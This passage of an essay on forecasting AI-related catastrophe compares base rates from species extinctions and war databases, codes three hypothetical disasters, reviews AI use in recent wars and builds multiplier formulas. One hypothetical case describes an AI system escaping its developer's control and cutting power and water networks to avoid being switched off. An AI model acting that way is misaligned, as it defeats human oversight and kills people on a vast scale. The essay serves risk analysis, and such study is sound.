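The denominator matters here as much as it does for war. If the unit is the arrival of a more capable species, the mammal record gives a 34% chance of extinction. If the unit is a year, the same losses spread over 40,000 years give about 0.001% a year, or 0.03% over 25 years, which is less than a thousandth of the per-arrival figure. Counting arrivals fits the argument about AI better, because the danger is supposed to come with a particular new ability. But a forecaster then has to estimate separately when such AI will arrive and how quickly extinction would follow.

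The estimate for this class also depends on the type of average. Freitas-Groff's collection gives an average of 6.69% but a geometric mean of 0.52%. A reader suggested that other human species would be a closer match. Freitas-Groff found that *Homo sapiens* might have driven out one of about 18 such species, or 6%, but omitted this figure because the evidence was too unclear.

Some critics reject using historical categories to estimate the risk of AI catastrophe. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents are not close enough matches for extinction by AI. It points out that even the collapse of the Soviet Union, a standard example of a nearly unique event, is much less unusual than extinction by AI would be. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes in *Extinction of the human species* that any route to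 human extinction would require something either very unlikely in the past or unprecedented.

The critics are right that no number from these classes is very reliable. Steinhardt's conditions are still useful without one, because we can observe whether AI is becoming less dependent on them.

### Coding three hypothetical events

The rules of a database or a forecast question determine which AI disasters could count in its results. Three hypothetical events show how these rules differ.

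- **Drone war.** Two countries are fighting over a border province, and 20,000 people have died. One side's autonomous drones attack a neighbouring country without orders. The neighbour joins the war, and another 300,000 people die over two years, two-thirds of them soldiers.
- **Pathogen attack.** Twelve people, who have never given their group a name, use AI to design a virus and release it. It kills 100 million people in two years.
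- **Runaway system.** An AI system escapes its developer's control and shuts down power and water networks to stop people from switching it off. Within three years, 900 million people die, mostly from hunger and disease.

The table shows how each set of rules would probably treat them. The last row is a prediction-market question, *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?*

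| Rules | Drone war | Pathogen attack | Runaway system |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCDP | Yes, interstate conflict | Probably not | No |
| COW | Yes, interstate war | No | No |
| Steinhardt's strict list (1% of humanity in under ten years) | No | Yes, as an epidemic | Yes, probably as a famine |
| LEAP, at least 50 deaths | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| LEAP, over 10% of humanity | No | No | Yes |
| Prediction market | No | No | Unclear |

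UCDP and COW would both count the drone war because governments are fighting each other. COW would count only soldiers' deaths, while UCDP would also count the deaths of civilians caught in the fighting. Neither would separate the deaths AI caused from those that would have happened anyway. The neighbour's part in the war might not fit UCDP's definition, which requires a dispute over territory or government. A country that fought only to stop stray drones would have no such dispute. COW requires only sustained combat between states. The total of 320,000 deaths is far below the 83 million needed for Steinhardt's list.

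A virus could qualify as a weapon under UCDP's broad definition of arms, and the release was a deliberate attack on civilians. But UCDP requires the attacker to be a government or an organised group with a name, and the twelve had not announced one. If they had, UCDP's coders might have to record 100 million deaths from one-sided violence, about 1,300 times the 2025 figure. COW would leave the attack out because there was no combat. On Steinhardt's list, the attack would raise the rate of epidemics but not of wars.

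Neither war database would count deaths caused by the runaway system, even if armies bombed the data centres, because the system is not a government or a group of people. Steinhardt's list has no category for technological disasters, so a future compiler would probably put these deaths under famine or disease.

LEAP's larger question easily covers the runaway system. The prediction market might not, although its title seems to describe this event, because its rules exclude incidents in which the operators knew about the risks and ignored them. Many developers publish assessments of how their systems might escape control, so a strict judge could decide that the operators had known. The rules also exclude deaths that result from human decisions with AI as a tool, which removes the pathogen attack and the fighting in the drone war.

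People who forecast war directly face the same difficulty. One Samotsvety forecaster, estimating the chance of a war with a million deaths in a year, remarked that a takeover by misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with its makers' goals) might be hard to classify.

Neither UCDP nor COW would list a runaway system if one occurred, so its absence from their data is no evidence that one is unlikely. Their rates are useful for the drone war, much less useful for the pathogen attack, and irrelevant to the runaway system.

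### AI in the wars of 2025 and 2026

Militaries already use AI in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, according to *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an explainer from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. The explainer illustrates the technology with a fictional attack, which it divides into six stages: collecting data, surveillance, identifying people and objects, selecting a target, striking it and assessing the result. Different algorithms can help at each stage. In the story, software that scans satellite images flags twelve sites as possible targets before anyone chooses one to attack.

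This makes it hard to say which deaths involve AI. AI is obviously involved when a drone steers itself into a vehicle. But if a piloted aircraft bombs a building that an algorithm picked out weeks earlier, nobody at the scene could tell that AI was involved.

Both armies in Ukraine use AI-powered drones, as Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*. Martyshchenko, in *Знайшов – уразив* ("Found it, hit it"), quotes an enthusiastic user who says AI can pick out a target from a kilometre away, even if the user cannot see it. These accounts show that soldiers use the technology, but they don't measure its effect on the number of deaths.

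Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said that drones account for about 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). This widely quoted figure does not measure how many deaths AI has added, because it includes drones that people steer themselves. Even a count of AI-guided strikes would not measure that, because without drones both armies would have relied more on artillery and other weapons.

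More direct evidence about deaths comes from Somalia, where the United States made early use of Project Maven, its AI targeting programme. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi 2026), an investigation for Airwars, found that civilian harm rose after the US military introduced AI and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. The Intercept published the same investigation as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The findings challenge advocates' claims that AI made targeting more accurate, but they do not prove that AI caused the rise, which could also have resulted from more strikes or looser rules for approving them.

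AI may affect deaths partly by changing the number of strikes. Suppose AI cuts civilian deaths per strike by 30% but finds targets so quickly that an air force carries out twice as many strikes. Civilian deaths would then rise by 40% (0.7 × 2 = 1.4), even though each strike had become safer. A forecast of deaths in war should therefore use total deaths rather than deaths per strike.

No major conflict database appears to record whether AI was involved in an attack. UCDP's definitions do not depend on the type of weapon, and ACLED's category for air and drone strikes does not separate drones with AI guidance from those without it. Governments are not supplying the missing data either. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) criticises Britain's defence ministry for failing to record civilian harm while it plans for more autonomous targeting. In the United States, *Questions for Congress*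 (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) lists what legislators should ask the Defense Department about AI targeting and its protections for civilians.

Claims about larger effects are still projections. Kakissis reports that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), says that specialised AI is already changing warfare but that general-purpose systems may eventually matter more. Experts interviewed for the paper feared that AI would leave leaders less time to decide and make it politically easier to go to war.

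One of the paper's examples is nuclear submarines, which deter attacks because they are hard to find. If AI made research on undersea sensors ten times faster from 2030, navies would make a century's progress by 2040. Submarines designed to stay hidden for decades might then become easy to find. Pruet and colleagues do not predict when, or whether, this will happen.

The war in Ukraine probably qualifies as an AI-enabled conflict, since AI affects how both sides fight. Most future wars between well-equipped armies probably will qualify too. The chance that AI is used in those wars will be close to 100%, so nearly all the uncertainty will be about whether it makes war more frequent or more deadly.

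### Adjusting a base rate for AI

A forecaster who thinks AI changes the risk of war should state the historical rate and the adjustment separately, so that readers can see how much each contributes to the forecast. In the discussion of Grilo's post, for example, Clare suggested that 1% a year or more would be a reasonable estimate of the chance of a war that kills at least a tenth of humanity. The rough rate extrapolated from wars since 1500 is 0.04% a year, so Clare's figure implies a multiplier of at least 25. Clare mentioned growing military capacity and the size of past disasters, but never stated or defended a multiplier.

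If the sizes of large wars follow a power law, one formula can cover both of AI's possible effects:

adjusted rate = base rate × F × K^(α − 1)

F is the factor by which AI multiplies the frequency of wars, and K is the factor by which it multiplies the deaths in each one. With Clauset's α of 1.53, doubling the deaths in every war (K = 2) multiplies the chance of passing a fixed threshold by 2^0.53, or 1.44. Grilo's argument about rarer wars depends on how much deadlier they become. If AI made wars half as frequent but four times as deadly, the two effects would almost cancel out (0.5 × 4^0.53 = 1.04). To reach Clare's multiplier of 25, wars would have to be about three times as frequent and almost 50 times as deadly.

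Suppose the question is whether a war that kills at least 1% of humanity will start in the next 25 years. Counting the two short wars since 1500 gives a base rate of 0.38% a year. The other ways of counting give one war or five instead of two.

The AI multiplier has much less evidence behind it. One Samotsvety forecaster put the ten-year chance of a war with a million deaths in a year at 25% without superintelligence and 60% with it. These chances correspond to yearly rates of 2.9% and 9.2%, a ratio of 3.2. Accounting for the forecaster's 40% chance of superintelligence lowers the overall multiplier to about 1.7. Applying these figures to much larger wars assumes that AI increases the frequency of wars of every size by the same factor.

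The table combines three versions of the historical rate with four assumptions about AI. Each percentage is the chance of at least one such war in 25 years, calculated with the Poisson formula.

| Assumed effect of AI | Multiplier | One past war | Two past wars | Five past wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each war kills half as many people | 0.69 | 3% | 6% | 15% |
| No effect | 1 | 5% | 9% | 21% |
| Wars 1.7 times as frequent | 1.7 | 8% | 15% | 33% |
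| Wars 3.2 times as frequent and twice as deadly | 4.6 | 20% | 35% | 67% |

A forecaster could report this as a 15% chance, up from 9% before the adjustment for AI, with a range from 3% to 67%. The choice of which past wars to count affects the estimate almost as much as the assumption about AI's effect. Changing the list of wars while holding AI's effect at 1.7 gives estimates from 8% to 33%, and changing AI's effect while holding the list at two wars gives estimates from 6% to 35%.

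The estimate also depends on the choice of exponent. Steinhardt's rule, which amounts to an α of 2, would raise the multiplier in the last row from 4.6 to 6.4 and the estimate with two past wars from 35% to 46%.

The multiplier should also leave out ordinary military progress, because the historical rate already reflects it. The period since 1500 includes the spread of firearms, the machine gun, the bomber and the nuclear missile. A forecaster who multiplies by 1.7 is claiming that AI will raise the risk beyond what such advances have done.

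No multiplier can account for an event that the historical class excludes. Making wars three times as frequent adds nothing to the estimated risk of a runaway system, because the rate of war never included it. That risk needs its own estimate, from species extinctions, expert judgement or an analysis of how such a system might fail. The forecaster can then add it to the adjusted rate of war:

total rate = rate of war × AI multiplier + rate of AI disasters outside war

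If those other disasters had a rate of 0.2% a year, the total in the example would be 0.85% a year, and the chance over 25 years would rise from 15% to 19%. The 0.2% is only an illustration, and the record of past wars cannot show whether it is too high or too low.
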